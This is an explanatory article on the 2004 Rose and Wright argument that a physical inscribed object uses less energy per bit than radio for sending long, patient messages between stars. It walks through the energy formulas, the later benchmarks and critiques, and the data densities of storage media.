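# The inscribed matter argument: sending physical messages instead of radio between the stars

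## The 2004 argument and its energy calculation

Inscribed matter is a physical object that carries a written message to its recipient, as a letter does. In September 2004, Christopher Rose, an electrical engineer at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and Gregory Wright, a physicist working as an independent consultant, argued in *Nature* that a sender in no hurry uses far less energy per bit by sending a long message to another star on such an object than by radio. They concluded that anyone looking for other civilizations should search our own solar system for artifacts as well as listen for signals.

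### Radio, probes and a question about wireless networks

By 2004, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had been a search for radio signals for most of its forty-five years. Cocconi and Morrison (1959) set out its programme in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*. They thought communication between stars was practical "so far as we know, only with electromagnetic waves", and they proposed listening near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits, because radio astronomers anywhere should know it. The message they imagined would run for years and then repeat.

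Frank Drake carried out the first such search in 1960. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 since, mostly for radio signals, with no confirmed detection of a technosignature, meaning any observable sign of technology beyond our own. *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* (2026) also reports no detection as of October 2026. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, describes one of the larger searches, which covered more than 70,000 stars with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. It found about 100 million candidate signals, all of which were traced to human sources. Margot infers that fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years hosts a transmitter that beams at us continuously and is strong enough for the search to detect, which would take about 2,300 times the effective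 power of the old Arecibo radar.

These signals are very narrow in frequency, because no natural source produces anything so narrow. They make good beacons but, as Margot grants, poor carriers of information. Rose and Wright were asking about long messages instead.

The idea of sending objects was already decades old in 2004. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, supposed that the nearest advanced society might be 100 light years away, with about a thousand likely stars within the same range. Bracewell doubted that such a society would keep a thousand transmitters running for years, each far more powerful than the megawatt Drake thought necessary to span only 10 light years, and suggested that it would send a modest probe to each star instead. The probe would orbit in the zone of habitable temperature, armoured against meteorites and radiation and powered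 by the star, and would call by radio from nearby to any technology it found. This would avoid the inverse-square weakening that a signal from a home transmitter suffers over the whole distance. Bracewell also wanted the probe to carry a large store of information and a computer able to converse, and thought that one might already be here. *Interstellar Probes*, a later study of the same strategy, credits Bracewell with the first proposals of this kind in the modern scientific literature. Bracewell did not work out the energy per bit, however, and the proposed probe is a working machine that uses radio for the last step, whereas Rose and Wright's object only has to be legible.

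Rose came to the question from mobile phones. According to Rutgers University's *E.T., Don't Phone Home; Drop a Line Instead* (2004), the original problem was how to get the most bits per second over a wireless channel. A device that transmits as soon as it has data often has to reach a distant receiver through interference from other devices. If the data can wait until the two devices happen to be close, the network carries more. Rose and Mian (2016), in *Inscribed Matter Communication*, describe the next step: two devices that come close enough might as well exchange a storage medium. Rose (2012), in *Research Is Just Plain Curiosity*, turned this into a game for a school audience. Half the students try to read messages to their partners across the room, all at once, in fifteen seconds. They then walk over to their partners and try again, and finally ball up the paper and throw it. On the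 project's web page, *Cosmic Communications*, Rose calls the interstellar result "an accidental outgrowth of work on terrestrial wireless".

In *ET Might Write, Not Radiate*, the slides of a later lecture, Rose and Wright (2006) state the thesis with two conditions, saying that messaging by inscribed matter is efficient if energy is important and delay is acceptable. Energy stands in for cost generally, and Rose told Peplow (2004), in *ET write home*, that it is "kind of a currency". Rose and Mian state the assumption more carefully, saying that energy has to be a proxy for engineering difficulty. Rose accepts that the comparison would be irrelevant for a civilization able to make a whole star blink. In Rose and Wright's main example, the latency (the time between sending a message and its arrival) is a thousand times that of radio. The abstract of the *Nature* paper, which MIT Black History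 reproduces in *Inscribed matter as an energy-efficient means of communication*, accordingly makes its claim only "if haste is unimportant".

### What each bit costs

Take a message of B bits. For the radio case Rose and Wright start from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. With a bandwidth of W hertz, a received power of P watts and noise of N₀ joules per hertz, a channel carries at most

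C = W log₂(1 + P/(N₀W))

bits per second. Solve this for the power that delivers B bits in T seconds, multiply by T, and the energy that must reach the receiver comes to N₀TW(2^(B/TW) − 1). This quantity falls as the bandwidth grows, towards a floor of B·N₀·ln 2, or about 0.69 N₀ per bit. Rose and Wright charge radio only the floor, which amounts to granting it unlimited bandwidth. The concession is smaller than it sounds: a link that carries one bit per second in each hertz needs N₀ per bit, only 1.44 times the minimum.

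Most of what the transmitter sends never reaches the receiver, however. If it radiated evenly in all directions, its energy at a distance D would cover a sphere of area 4πD², and a dish of collecting area A would catch the fraction A/4πD². A transmitting dish does better by concentrating the energy towards the target by a factor G, its gain. So the sender must spend at least

E(radio) = B·N₀·ln 2·(4πD²/AG).

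For two equal dishes, the gain is 4πA/λ², where λ is the wavelength, and the factor in brackets simplifies to (λD/A)². Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the energy required. The aperture, the diameter of the dish or mirror that sends or collects the signal, has a larger effect, since doubling it at both ends quadruples both areas and cuts the energy to a sixteenth.

The formula for matter is shorter:

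E(matter) = ½(B/ρ)v².

Here ρ is the information density in bits per kilogram, so B/ρ is the mass of the message. The speed is v, and the expression is the message's kinetic energy. Rose and Wright show that for a fixed distance and travel time, the peak kinetic energy is lowest when the speed is constant.

An object in empty space keeps its speed without further pushing, so a longer trip takes more time but no more energy. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) contrasts an artifact, which can arrive whole, with a beam, which in all realistic cases is wider than its receiver and loses most of its energy. The object does need extra energy to escape its star's gravity, but Rose and Wright find that this is small once the speed exceeds about twice the escape velocity.

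On the ground, unlike in space, a message must be thrown faster to travel farther. The 2004 paper also includes a calculation for this case, assuming a handheld receiver at 1 gigahertz and a storage medium about as dense as RNA. At 10 metres, radio takes 1.3×10⁷ times as much energy as throwing the message. This ratio grows in proportion to distance on the ground, but with the square of distance between the stars.

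Writing the message also takes energy. The authors base their estimate on the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies its 4.6 million DNA bases in about twenty minutes. They calculate about 6×10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit from its consumption of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. This is negligible compared with the launch energies below.

### From Arecibo to Arecibo

The paper's main example puts two dishes 10,000 light years apart, each the size of Arecibo, the 305-metre radio telescope that stood in Puerto Rico until 2020. They work at 10 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3 centimetres, with noise at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. The inscribed matter carries 10²² bits per kilogram, close to the paper's figure for single xenon atoms placed on nickel. It travels at one thousandth of the speed of light, or 300 kilometres per second, and arrives after ten million years.

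At 3 kelvin, N₀ is about 4.1×10⁻²³ joules, so the receiver needs about 2.9×10⁻²³ joules per bit. The beam is about a light year across when it arrives, and the dish collects one part in 1.5×10²⁷ of the transmitted energy. The sender must therefore transmit about 4×10⁴ joules per bit. A kilogram moving at 300 kilometres per second has a kinetic energy of 4.5×10¹⁰ joules, which is 4.5×10⁻¹² joules per bit when divided among 10²² bits.

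The energy ratio, Ω, is the energy needed to radiate a message divided by the energy needed to send it as matter, so matter takes less energy when Ω is above 1. In this example Ω is nearly 10¹⁶. The paper gives a bound of 5×10¹⁵ because the constant in its formula for Ω is half of what its two energy formulas imply. This factor of two favours radio but makes little difference to a ratio this large.

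To picture the gap, take the whole kilogram. Radiating its 10²² bits would use a little more than one second of the Sun's entire output, while launching it takes the energy of about ten tonnes of TNT. The authors prefer a bag of sugar. If the object costs as much as lifting a 5-pound bag onto a shelf, then according to Rose (2011), in *Write Or Radiate*, the radio message costs a 24-megaton explosion. (The 2006 slides have 2 megatons, which is a slip.)

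The figure of 5×10¹⁵ assumes that the transmitter wastes no energy and uses ideal coding, and that the launcher turns all of its energy into motion, so Ω is a true lower bound only for a launcher without losses. Launcher losses would make little difference to a ratio this large, but dish size matters much more. If both dishes were as wide as the Earth, a case that appears on Rose and Wright's own chart, the same formula would give a ratio of about 0.002, meaning that radio would use several hundred times less energy. The figure is therefore specific to the two antennas assumed, and it shrinks for any civilization that builds much bigger ones.

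### Shielding and braking

The object described so far is a bare block of data that flies past its destination at 300 kilometres per second. Astronomy magazine noted in 2004 that the argument relied on blocks given an initial "fling", with no rocket aboard. Rose and Wright had meant to leave the problem of delivery for later, but Rose says they added an answer because referees wanted one. They also estimated aiming errors and the energy needed to send messages to many stars at once, and judged that neither changes the result.

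Shielding is the larger of Rose and Wright's two penalties. Over ten million years, cosmic rays break bonds and displace atoms, and a text written atom by atom can tolerate little of this damage. Rose and Wright use the thickness of rock that would leave a tenth of a population of bacteria viable after that time. This gives a ball of rock 3 metres in radius, which they estimate raises the mass, and so the launch energy, by a factor of 3.4×10⁶. Such a ball weighs about 340 tonnes, so the factor fits a message of about 100 grams. The amount of rock is fixed, so a heavier message spreads it over more bits. This is why they recommend matter for long archives, and why radio takes less energy for messages below a minimum length. Bacterial survival is only a stand-in for the survival of a text. Copies and error-correcting codes might allow much less rock, and Rose and Wright say the damage needs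 better study.

To stop at the far end, the object has to carry propellant all the way and then fire it forwards. According to the rocket equation, this multiplies the launch mass by e^(v/gI), where g is the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface and I is the specific impulse, a measure, in seconds, of how much push a rocket gets from each unit of propellant. The paper gives round figures of 100 seconds for chemical rockets, 10,000 for nuclear electric ones and a million for fusion. It uses 20,000, which makes the exponent 1.53 and the mass penalty 4.6. Since the rocket has to stop the rock along with the message, the two penalties multiply, and the ratio drops from 5×10¹⁵ to about 3×10⁸, which the paper rounds to 10⁸. On the sugar-bag scale, the radio message now takes as much energy as lifting a 200,000-ton cruise liner by a metre.

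That is still a very large advantage, but it depends on the choice of rocket. Specific impulse appears in the exponent, so a moderately worse engine requires far more energy. The braking penalties at 20,000 and 2,000 seconds come from the 2004 paper. The other rows below apply its formula to the same trip with the same shielding.

| Specific impulse | Braking penalty | Ω after shielding and braking |
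|---|---|---|
| 20,000 s | 4.6 | 3×10⁸ |
| 10,000 s | 21 | 7×10⁷ |
| 5,000 s | 450 | 3×10⁶ |
| 2,000 s | 4.4×10⁶ | about 330 |
| 1,000 s | 2×10¹³ | 0.0001 |

Break-even requires a specific impulse of about 1,450 seconds, far above what chemical rockets reach. The advantage depends as strongly on travel speed as on engine efficiency. At one hundredth of light speed, even the 20,000-second engine incurs the penalty of 4.4×10⁶, and the launch energy per kilogram is a hundred times higher. With the same rock around the message, that leaves a ratio of about 3, although a trip of only one million years would need less rock. A sender with a poor engine can recover the advantage by sending the message more slowly, but this exposes it to cosmic rays for longer.

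The formula also counts only propellant, leaving out the mass of the engine and its power supply and the difficulty of building machinery that starts on command after ten million years in the cold. An inert block would need no such machinery. Adding a rocket to stop the object makes it more like Bracewell's probe.

### Repetition and waiting

The formulas also omit the energy needed to repeat a radio message. A radio wave passes a planet once, and Grimaldi notes that an emission can be detected only if it crosses the Earth while someone is observing. A sender thousands of light years away cannot know whether the recipients have evolved yet or are already extinct. The sender therefore has to repeat the message, using the full amount of energy each time, whereas an object stays where it lands.

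Rose and Wright quantify this with a simple model. At any given site, a civilization arises once in a billion years on average and lasts a million years on average, so the site is inhabited about one thousandth of the time. On these assumptions, they find that a sender must repeat the message 2×10⁵ times for a 99 per cent chance that someone receives it, and 2×10⁷ times for a 99.99 per cent chance. Multiplying the earlier results by 2×10⁵ would raise the ratio for even the 2,000-second rocket from about 330 to nearly 10⁸.

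Nobody has measured either rate, and the number of repetitions needed depends on whether the model treats them as independent. If each try were independent and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 4,600 tries would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. That is roughly a fortieth of the paper's figure. Repetitions in close succession raise the odds less than independent tries do, because an empty site tends to stay empty for hundreds of millions of years.

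Under the same model, if civilizations arise at a site once in a billion years on average, an object that reaches an empty site must stay readable for about 4.6 billion years to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting until one appears. The 3 metres of rock shielding are meant to protect it for ten million years. A comparison that counts repeated radio transmissions should also count the extra protection the object needs while it waits. That protection would have to come from much more shielding or from a landing place that supplies it, such as several metres below the surface of a moon, where a message would be safer but also much harder to find.

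## Later calculations and objections

The 2004 calculation compared inscribed matter with radio. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, by Michael Hippke of Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, Paul Leyland and John Learned, compared it with a stronger alternative, an X-ray laser. The paper still finds that matter takes less energy over long distances at low speeds, but by a much smaller margin for fast probes and nearby stars. Other critics accepted the energy calculation but doubted that energy per bit is enough to determine how anyone would send a message.

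### Probes against X-ray lasers

For a probe, the number of bits delivered per joule is

C(probe) = ηS/(Lv²).

S is the information density, v the speed and η the efficiency of the propulsion. L is a relativistic correction that barely matters at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). The formula is the reciprocal of the 2004 one, except that Hippke, Leyland and Learned count the kinetic energy twice, once for launch and once for braking. With 10²⁶ bits per kilogram and perfect propulsion, a probe at 0.1c delivers about 10¹¹ bits per joule.

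For a light beam between two equal apertures they use

C(light) = η·D⁴/(d²λ),

with the aperture D in metres, the distance d in parsecs (3.26 light years each) and the wavelength λ in nanometres. The formula assumes one bit per photon received. Halving the wavelength concentrates the beam on a quarter of the area but doubles the energy of each photon, so the bits per joule double. A sender therefore gains by using the shortest wavelength it can focus, and the authors take 1 nanometre.

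Setting the two expressions equal gives the aperture at which light and matter cost the same. The authors put it at about 1 kilometre for a 0.1c probe over 1.3 parsecs, the distance of Alpha Centauri. Worked through without rounding, their formulas give these values:

| Probe speed | 1.3 parsecs | 100 parsecs | 1,000 parsecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.7 km | 6 km | 18 km |
| 0.01c | 2 km | 18 km | 58 km |
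| 0.001c | 7 km | 58 km | 180 km |

At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, in the near infrared, every aperture in the table grows by a factor of 5.6. (Hippke (2017), in *Benchmarking information carriers*, gives 1,000 kilometres for this wavelength at 1.3 parsecs, but the same formula yields under 4.)

If two 305-metre X-ray mirrors replaced the two Arecibo dishes in the 2004 example, still 10,000 light years apart, the energy ratio would be far smaller. By the benchmark's formula, it would fall from 3×10⁸ to about 15 after the 2004 penalties for rock and braking. However, nobody can build such mirrors. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, Bailer-Jones (2026) points out that X-rays take a lot of energy to generate and are hard to form into a beam, and expects interstellar links to use visible or near-infrared light. At a near-infrared wavelength of 1 micrometre, the ratio would be about 15,000.

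The benchmark also favours the probe in several ways. Its storage density is too high for the molecule the paper describes, a carbon chain carrying fluorine and fluorocarbon groups. Each link in the chain stores about 1.6 bits and weighs about 100 atomic mass units, which gives 10²⁵ bits per kilogram. The paper suggests that the payload might be a fifth of the probe's mass, which reduces the density to 2×10²⁴, a fiftieth of the benchmark figure. Because light's efficiency rises with the fourth power of the aperture, this correction shrinks the apertures in the table by a factor of only 2.7, and better detectors also change little. *Communicating at a record 14.5 bits per received photon* (Dacha, Essiambre and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate far above the assumed one bit per photon, but this would only roughly halve the apertures.

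Perfect propulsion is a more doubtful assumption. Hippke, Leyland and Learned have in mind something like Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push gram-sized sails to 0.2c with a 100-gigawatt laser array 10 kilometres across. By Bailer-Jones's formula for such sails, one that reaches 0.085c must receive about twelve times as much light energy as it ends up with in kinetic energy. The laser behind it also cannot slow it down. They suggest braking against the light of the target star, but only from a few per cent of light speed. The sender could also use the laser array as a transmitter. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, it could match the 0.1c probe over 1.3 parsecs if the recipients had a receiver 1.4 kilometres wide.

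Matter also has an advantage in data volume. On the benchmark's figures, a one-gram probe holds 10²³ bits and takes about two minutes to launch, while a gigabit-per-second laser link would need three million years to send as much. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, divide the bits in a package by its travel time and conclude that the data rate of matter is inversely proportional to distance, while that of light is inversely proportional to the square of distance. Their calculation describes a single package; if a sender launches one every day, one arrives every day after the first, whatever the distance.

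### Receivers that use a star as a lens

Hippke, Leyland and Learned make one exception in favour of light, for receivers that use a star as a lens. A star's gravity bends the light that passes its edge, so rays from a distant source converge far behind it. For the Sun, this focus begins at about 550 astronomical units (au, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and continues outwards along a line. Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. II. Application to the solar gravitational lens*, calculates that a 1-metre telescope at 600 au collects as much light as an ordinary telescope 75 kilometres wide. From this, Hippke, Leyland and Learned conclude that metre-sized transmitters paired with such receivers outperform a 0.1c probe over 1.3 parsecs and match it at about 1,000 parsecs.

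The benchmark's formula does not support that conclusion. A 1-metre X-ray transmitter and an effective receiver of 75 kilometres deliver about 3×10⁹ bits per joule over 1.3 parsecs, a thirtieth of the probe's 10¹¹. To match the probe, the transmitter would have to be about 6 metres wide at that distance and about 4.5 kilometres wide at 1,000 parsecs. With the corrected density of 2×10²⁴ bits per kilogram, the 1-metre transmitter delivers slightly more bits per joule than the probe at Alpha Centauri, but far fewer at 1,000 parsecs. In visible light, Hippke estimates that a pair of metre-sized telescopes would achieve only about 10⁷ bits per joule from Alpha Centauri.

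A gravitational lens at the sender's end might improve these figures. The benchmark counts the gain for receivers only, but Turyshev (2023), in *Gravitational lensing for interstellar power transmission*, finds that a star can strengthen a signal at either end. The alignment has to be very good, because for a Sun-like star near the transmitter and a receiver 10 parsecs away, the bright centre of the pattern extends only 156 metres from the axis at a wavelength of 1 micrometre.

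The receiving telescope also has to look straight at its star and pick the signal out of the glowing corona, which requires either a very good coronagraph or, in Hippke's design, a 10-metre shade flying 78 kilometres ahead. The corona's gas spoils the focus for radio below about 123 gigahertz, so the lens cannot help the 10-gigahertz link of 2004. The telescope must also sit exactly opposite the sender, so the recipients have to know where the sender is before they build it. *Laser Communication with Proxima and Alpha Centauri using the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2021) proposes searching the Sun's focal region for other civilizations' transmitters because of this geometry. The lens is a serious competitor to the probe for two civilizations already in touch, but it does not help a sender who wants to leave an archive for strangers.

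### Shielding without the rock

Rose and Wright's largest penalty came from 3 metres of rock shielding. The benchmark omits the shielding, lets cosmic rays through, and uses the mass for spare copies and error-correcting codes instead. According to its figures, 3 centimetres of polyethylene stop only about 10 per cent of the rays and 10 centimetres about 30 per cent, so a complete shield would need several metres.

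They estimate that about 11 fast particles cross each square centimetre every second and that roughly a tenth of them strike something inside a centimetre-sized block, which makes about 10⁸ collisions per cubic centimetre per year. Each collision displaces fewer than a thousand atoms, so at most 10¹¹ atoms out of 10²³ move in a year. Over the ten million years of the 2004 journey, the same rate would displace about one atom in 100,000. Bacteria cannot survive that much damage without repair, but a text with a good code can, provided that the code allows for damage in tunnels and clusters.

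The probe still needs a shield against dust and gas. At 0.1c, the benchmark design uses a front shield 1 centimetre thick, plus a millimetre for every parsec travelled, and makes the probe a long thin rod to keep the shield small. For a rod a hundred times as long as it is wide, shielding adds about 1 per cent to the payload. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) repeats the finding that shields add little to the payload below 0.2c, and Bailer-Jones also arrives at a thickness of about a centimetre. These are not independent confirmations, because the benchmark and Bailer-Jones both rely on the same 2017 simulations of dust impacts. Bailer-Jones adds that nobody has tested such impacts experimentally at these speeds, and that a large grain could still destroy the craft.

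If the benchmark is right about cosmic rays, the rock can be left out, which restores the 2004 ratio almost fully, to about 10¹⁵ with braking included. But the benchmark also predicts that brittleness and cracking will become a problem after about a million years. A probe at 0.1c can cross the Galaxy in that time, while the 2004 object, at 0.001c, needs 10 million years to travel its 10,000 light years. The case for leaving out the rock is therefore weakest for slow journeys, where sending matter saves the most energy.

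### Short messages

Jill Tarter, then director of the SETI Institute's research centre, told Peplow that the first contact is the most important and does not need a long message. Tarter was happy to look for artifacts too but was "sticking with radio".

Rose concedes that radio is better for short messages and puts the break-even message size for the Arecibo example at 10¹⁴ bits, about the written contents of the Library of Congress. That figure seems to be for a distance of 1,000 light years rather than 10,000. The ball of rock weighs 3.4×10⁵ kilograms, and launching it at 300 kilometres per second with propellant for braking takes about 7×10¹⁶ joules, however little data it carries. At 10,000 light years radio takes about 4×10⁴ joules per bit, which puts the break-even near 2×10¹² bits, or 200 gigabytes. At 1,000 light years radio takes a hundredth as much energy per bit, and the break-even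 rises to about 2×10¹⁴ bits. Peplow reports Rose's figure, as 100 terabits, for a star 1,000 light years away.

Tarter's point still holds after the correction. Sending a greeting of a thousand bits over 10,000 light years by radio takes about 12 kilowatt-hours. Even with the 2×10⁵ repetitions that Rose and Wright thought necessary, it takes several thousand times less energy than launching the rock. Without the rock, however, a one-kilogram object would break even with radio at about 5 million bits, roughly the data in a photograph.

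George, Chen and Varshney (2021), in *Limits of Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, give the objection a formal basis. They treat the search as a test of whether nature produced the data or somebody engineered them. The searcher sets an acceptable rate of false alarms and chooses the test that misses the fewest real signals. A sender who only wants to be detected needs much less power than one who wants the message to be read, and George and colleagues conclude that the known advantage of inscribed matter holds only for messages carrying a lot of information. An artifact also has to look different from its surroundings, and making it large or odd enough may take energy that the 2004 calculation left out.

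Hippke, Leyland and Learned suggest that two civilizations would first make contact by light, perhaps through a beacon, and then send most of their data by probe. This works only if both civilizations exist at the same time, so it gives up the chance of reaching one that does not exist yet.

### Aim

Paul Horowitz, a Harvard physicist who worked on searches for laser signals, questioned in Astronomy whether anyone could launch a pellet with a reasonable chance of hitting its target. Rose and Wright had considered one source of error, the gravity of stars along the way. Each star bends the object's path by an angle of about 2GM/(v²y), where M is the star's mass, v the object's speed and y the distance at which it passes the star. For a journey of 10,000 light years at 0.001c, they calculated an average miss of 0.14 light years and concluded that aim is "not a big problem".

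This miss is an angle of only about three seconds of arc, but 0.14 light years is about 9,000 au, some 300 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. The star's gravity would barely deflect an object passing that far out at 300 kilometres per second, because the escape speed there is under half a kilometre per second. The estimate also omits the target's motion. If the sender misjudges the star's velocity by one metre per second, ten million years of travel add another 0.03 light years to the miss.

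So the object has to steer. Steering takes little energy. A correction made 100 light years before arrival needs a sideways change in velocity of about 0.4 kilometres per second, compared with 300 for braking. But as with braking, something on board must still work. Bailer-Jones describes two ways a craft could find its position, from the shifting angles between nearby stars or from the pulses of spinning neutron stars, and both need instruments and a computer. Horowitz's objection therefore barely changes the energy ratio, but it rules out using an inert block to reach a chosen planet.

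Pinault and colleagues mention that a sender could avoid aiming by scattering enormous numbers of microscopic grains and letting the motions of the Galaxy carry some of them to other systems. This might take less energy than targeted delivery. At 10²² bits per kilogram, a grain 0.3 micrometres in radius could hold about 3 million bits. The writing might not survive, however, because hot gas wears away the surface of grains this small.

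### Broadcasting

A radio signal sent in all directions reaches every star within range, whereas each package goes to only one. Rose and Wright reply by comparing an isotropic transmitter with a separate package for each of the 1.1×10¹¹ stars in a uniform sphere 10,000 light years in radius. Their slide gives an energy ratio above 10²⁸ in favor of packages, so the energy needed for the broadcast would be more than enough to send them all.

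The slide's ratio is too high. Radiating in all directions gives up the transmitting dish's gain, which is about 10⁹ for an Arecibo-sized dish at 10 gigahertz. Multiplying the original 5×10¹⁵ by this gain gives 5×10²⁴, around 2,000 times less than the slide's figure. Dividing that by the number of stars leaves a ratio of about 4×10¹³, or 3×10⁶ after the penalties for rock and braking. The reply still holds by a wide margin, but Rose's claim that the sphere would have to be ten times larger than the visible universe before radio broke even is wrong. The corrected figures put break-even at some tens of billions of light years, about the size of the visible universe.

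Larger transmitting dishes would not reduce the total energy radio needs to cover the whole sky, because a narrower beam has to sweep over more directions. X-rays also lose their advantage, because a single photon at 1 nanometre carries about seven million times the energy that radio needs per bit at the receiver.

Sending a shielded package to every star in the sphere, however, takes about 8×10²⁷ joules, or 21 seconds of the Sun's output, and enough rock to make an asteroid about 30 kilometres across. For the same energy, an isotropic transmitter could send about 2×10¹⁴ bits to all of them. Packages therefore use less energy than radio only for messages longer than this, a threshold roughly a hundred times higher than for a single star. Radio is the better way for a civilization to tell everyone it exists, but packages are better for sending everyone its library, if it can wait and can supply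 the rock.

### Haste, cost and recognition

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, answered the paper in a Space.com column, *Does ET Use Snail Mail?* He imagines a star 100 light years away. A package traveling at 0.001c would take 100,000 years to arrive, while a light beam carrying 10 gigabits per second could transmit the texts of the Library of Congress in under a day and reach the star in a century. The beam would need ten trillion watts, or 1,000 joules per bit, compared with about 4 joules per bit for two Arecibo dishes at that distance. Shostak in effect accepts the higher energy use in exchange for speed, and suggests that sunlight could supply the energy.

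Shostak also proposes to cut the power radio needs about a millionfold with an array of widely separated dishes. Spreading the dishes apart narrows the central beam but also puts less of the power into it. The received power depends on the total area of the dishes, so the saving would require about a million times as much dish area.

The two sides hardly disagree about haste, since Rose and Wright's result applies only when the sender can be patient. Bailer-Jones, writing about spacecraft in general, asks whether it is really necessary to arrive within a human lifetime. A sender can also launch the matter faster. At 0.1c it takes only ten times as long as light to arrive, but the energy per kilogram is 10,000 times what it is at 0.001c, and kilometre-sized lasers compete in this range.

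Woodruff Sullivan of the University of Washington, who cautiously endorsed the paper in the same issue of *Nature*, doubted that energy per bit would be the main criterion for choosing a medium. This objection is harder to answer, because Rose and Mian's condition that energy must be a proxy for engineering difficulty is an assumption about unknown builders, and it clearly fails in some cases. A probe that navigates and brakes after ten million years may use very little energy and still be much harder to make than a transmitter, which can stay at home where its owners can repair it.

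Sullivan also questioned whether anyone would recognise an inscribed object as a message, but allowed that a signal might go unrecognised too. George and colleagues suspect that the long, thin rod suited to the benchmark's shields would not be the best shape for getting noticed. Vidal and colleagues return to something like Bracewell's probe, which would carry antennas as well as a store of writing and could also report home. This deals with the problem of recognition, but the electronics must survive both the journey and the wait for someone to contact the probe.

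## What storage media and launched objects have shown

The energy ratio is proportional to information density, so the 2004 result depends on how much a sender can write on each kilogram. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, each carry inscribed matter in the form of a gold-plated record of sounds and pictures. Rose and Wright applied their formula to the spacecraft, an idea Rose credits to Leslie Sage, an editor at *Nature*.

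### Voyager against Arecibo

Rose and Wright count 10⁹ bits on a craft of 900 kilograms, or about 10⁶ bits per kilogram. They put the energy of a catapult launch at about 800 joules per bit, enough to bring the craft to 42 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Sun from the Earth's orbit. Radio between two Arecibo dishes takes less energy per bit out to about 2,000 light years, or about 1,400 without the factor of two by which the paper's formula for Ω favours radio. The slides estimate that the craft would need about 100,000 years to reach the nearest star, so a trip of 2,000 light years would take nearly 50 million years.

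With a rocket in place of the catapult, the break-even distance is nine times longer. It shrinks with the square root of the amount of data carried, because radio's energy per bit grows with the square of the distance. Astronomy also described a version with three DVDs in place of the record. That craft carries 10¹¹ bits and breaks even at about 200 light years. With a gram of RNA, it breaks even at a thousandth of a light year, roughly twice the distance from the Sun to Neptune. The whole craft then holds only 4×10¹⁸ bits per kilogram, about a millionth of the RNA's density, because its other 900 kilograms must be launched too.

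The object in the main 2004 example travels much faster than Voyager and has to hold far more data per kilogram to be worth launching. If it held Voyager's 10⁶ bits per kilogram instead of 10²², its energy advantage over radio would fall from a factor of 5×10¹⁵ to 0.5. Radio would then take half as much energy, even before any allowance for shielding or braking.

### Calculated and demonstrated densities

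The table gives the ratio for the same trip at other densities. Its last column applies the 2004 penalties for rock and braking to a message of 100 grams. The glass and DNA figures come from experiments published in 2026, and the rest come from Rose and Wright's slides.

| Medium | Bits per kilogram | Basis | Ω before penalties | Ω after rock and braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, whole craft | 10⁶ | launched | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
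| Paper, 1,000 dots per inch | 2×10¹⁰ | calculated | 10⁴ | 0.0006 |
| DVD | 3×10¹² | mass-produced | 2×10⁶ | 0.1 |
| Silica glass | 6×10¹⁴ | laboratory writing | 3×10⁸ | 20 |
| Magnetic iron oxide | 2×10¹⁷ | calculated | 10¹¹ | 6,000 |
| Silica, optical lithography | 4×10¹⁸ | calculated | 2×10¹² | 10⁵ |
| Silica, electron-beam lithography | 1.5×10²¹ | calculated | 8×10¹⁴ | 5×10⁷ |
| Xenon atoms on nickel | 1.7×10²² | calculated from placed atoms | 9×10¹⁵ | 6×10⁸ |
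| DNA | 3.4×10²³ | kilobyte files, read back | 2×10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| RNA | 3.6×10²⁴ | calculated | 2×10¹⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Lithium and beryllium, one atom per bit | 7.5×10²⁵ | calculated | 4×10¹⁹ | 2×10¹² |

Most of the calculated figures leave out the material that supports the writing. The figure for electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a fine beam of electrons, is based on solid silica with one bit in every cube 7 nanometres wide. But lithography writes on surfaces, and on a wafer half a millimetre thick with writing on one side, the density would be about 75,000 times lower. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* similarly gives magnetic and solid-state disks about 10²¹ bits per kilogram, based on a recording layer 10 nanometres thick. Vidal and colleagues put solid-state devices at about 10¹⁵, a million times less.

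The xenon figure allows more mass for the support, with nearly 600 nickel atoms under each xenon atom. But atom-by-atom writing has only been done on a very small scale. In 2016 a Dutch group led by Sander Otte made a rewritable memory with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can move single atoms. According to Physics Today's *News publications place a kilobyte rewritable atomic memory within physics history*, the group evaporated chlorine atoms onto copper, where they settled into a grid with a few gaps. An IBM researcher quoted by WSHU (2016), a public radio station, said the group had automated the process enough to write a thousand characters, whereas IBM had earlier repositioned only 12 atoms. A thousand characters is about 8,000 bits. If the copper weighed one gram, the object would hold 8×10⁶ bits per kilogram, only slightly more than Voyager.

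DNA has stored data at higher densities. Gimpel, Remschak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of state-of-the-art error-correction coding*, stored files of 5, 17 and 19 kilobytes in 11,293 short strands. They diluted the samples in steps, copied the remaining strands, sequenced them and tried to decode the files. The best coding schemes still worked when only about two copies of each strand were left on average. That corresponds to 43 exabytes per gram, or 3.4×10²³ bits per kilogram, compared with an earlier record of 26 exabytes per gram. The team reached 117 exabytes per gram in simulations and put the theoretical limit for double-stranded DNA at 227. Rose and Wright's figure for RNA is twice that limit because they assumed a single strand with no spare copies and no error correction.

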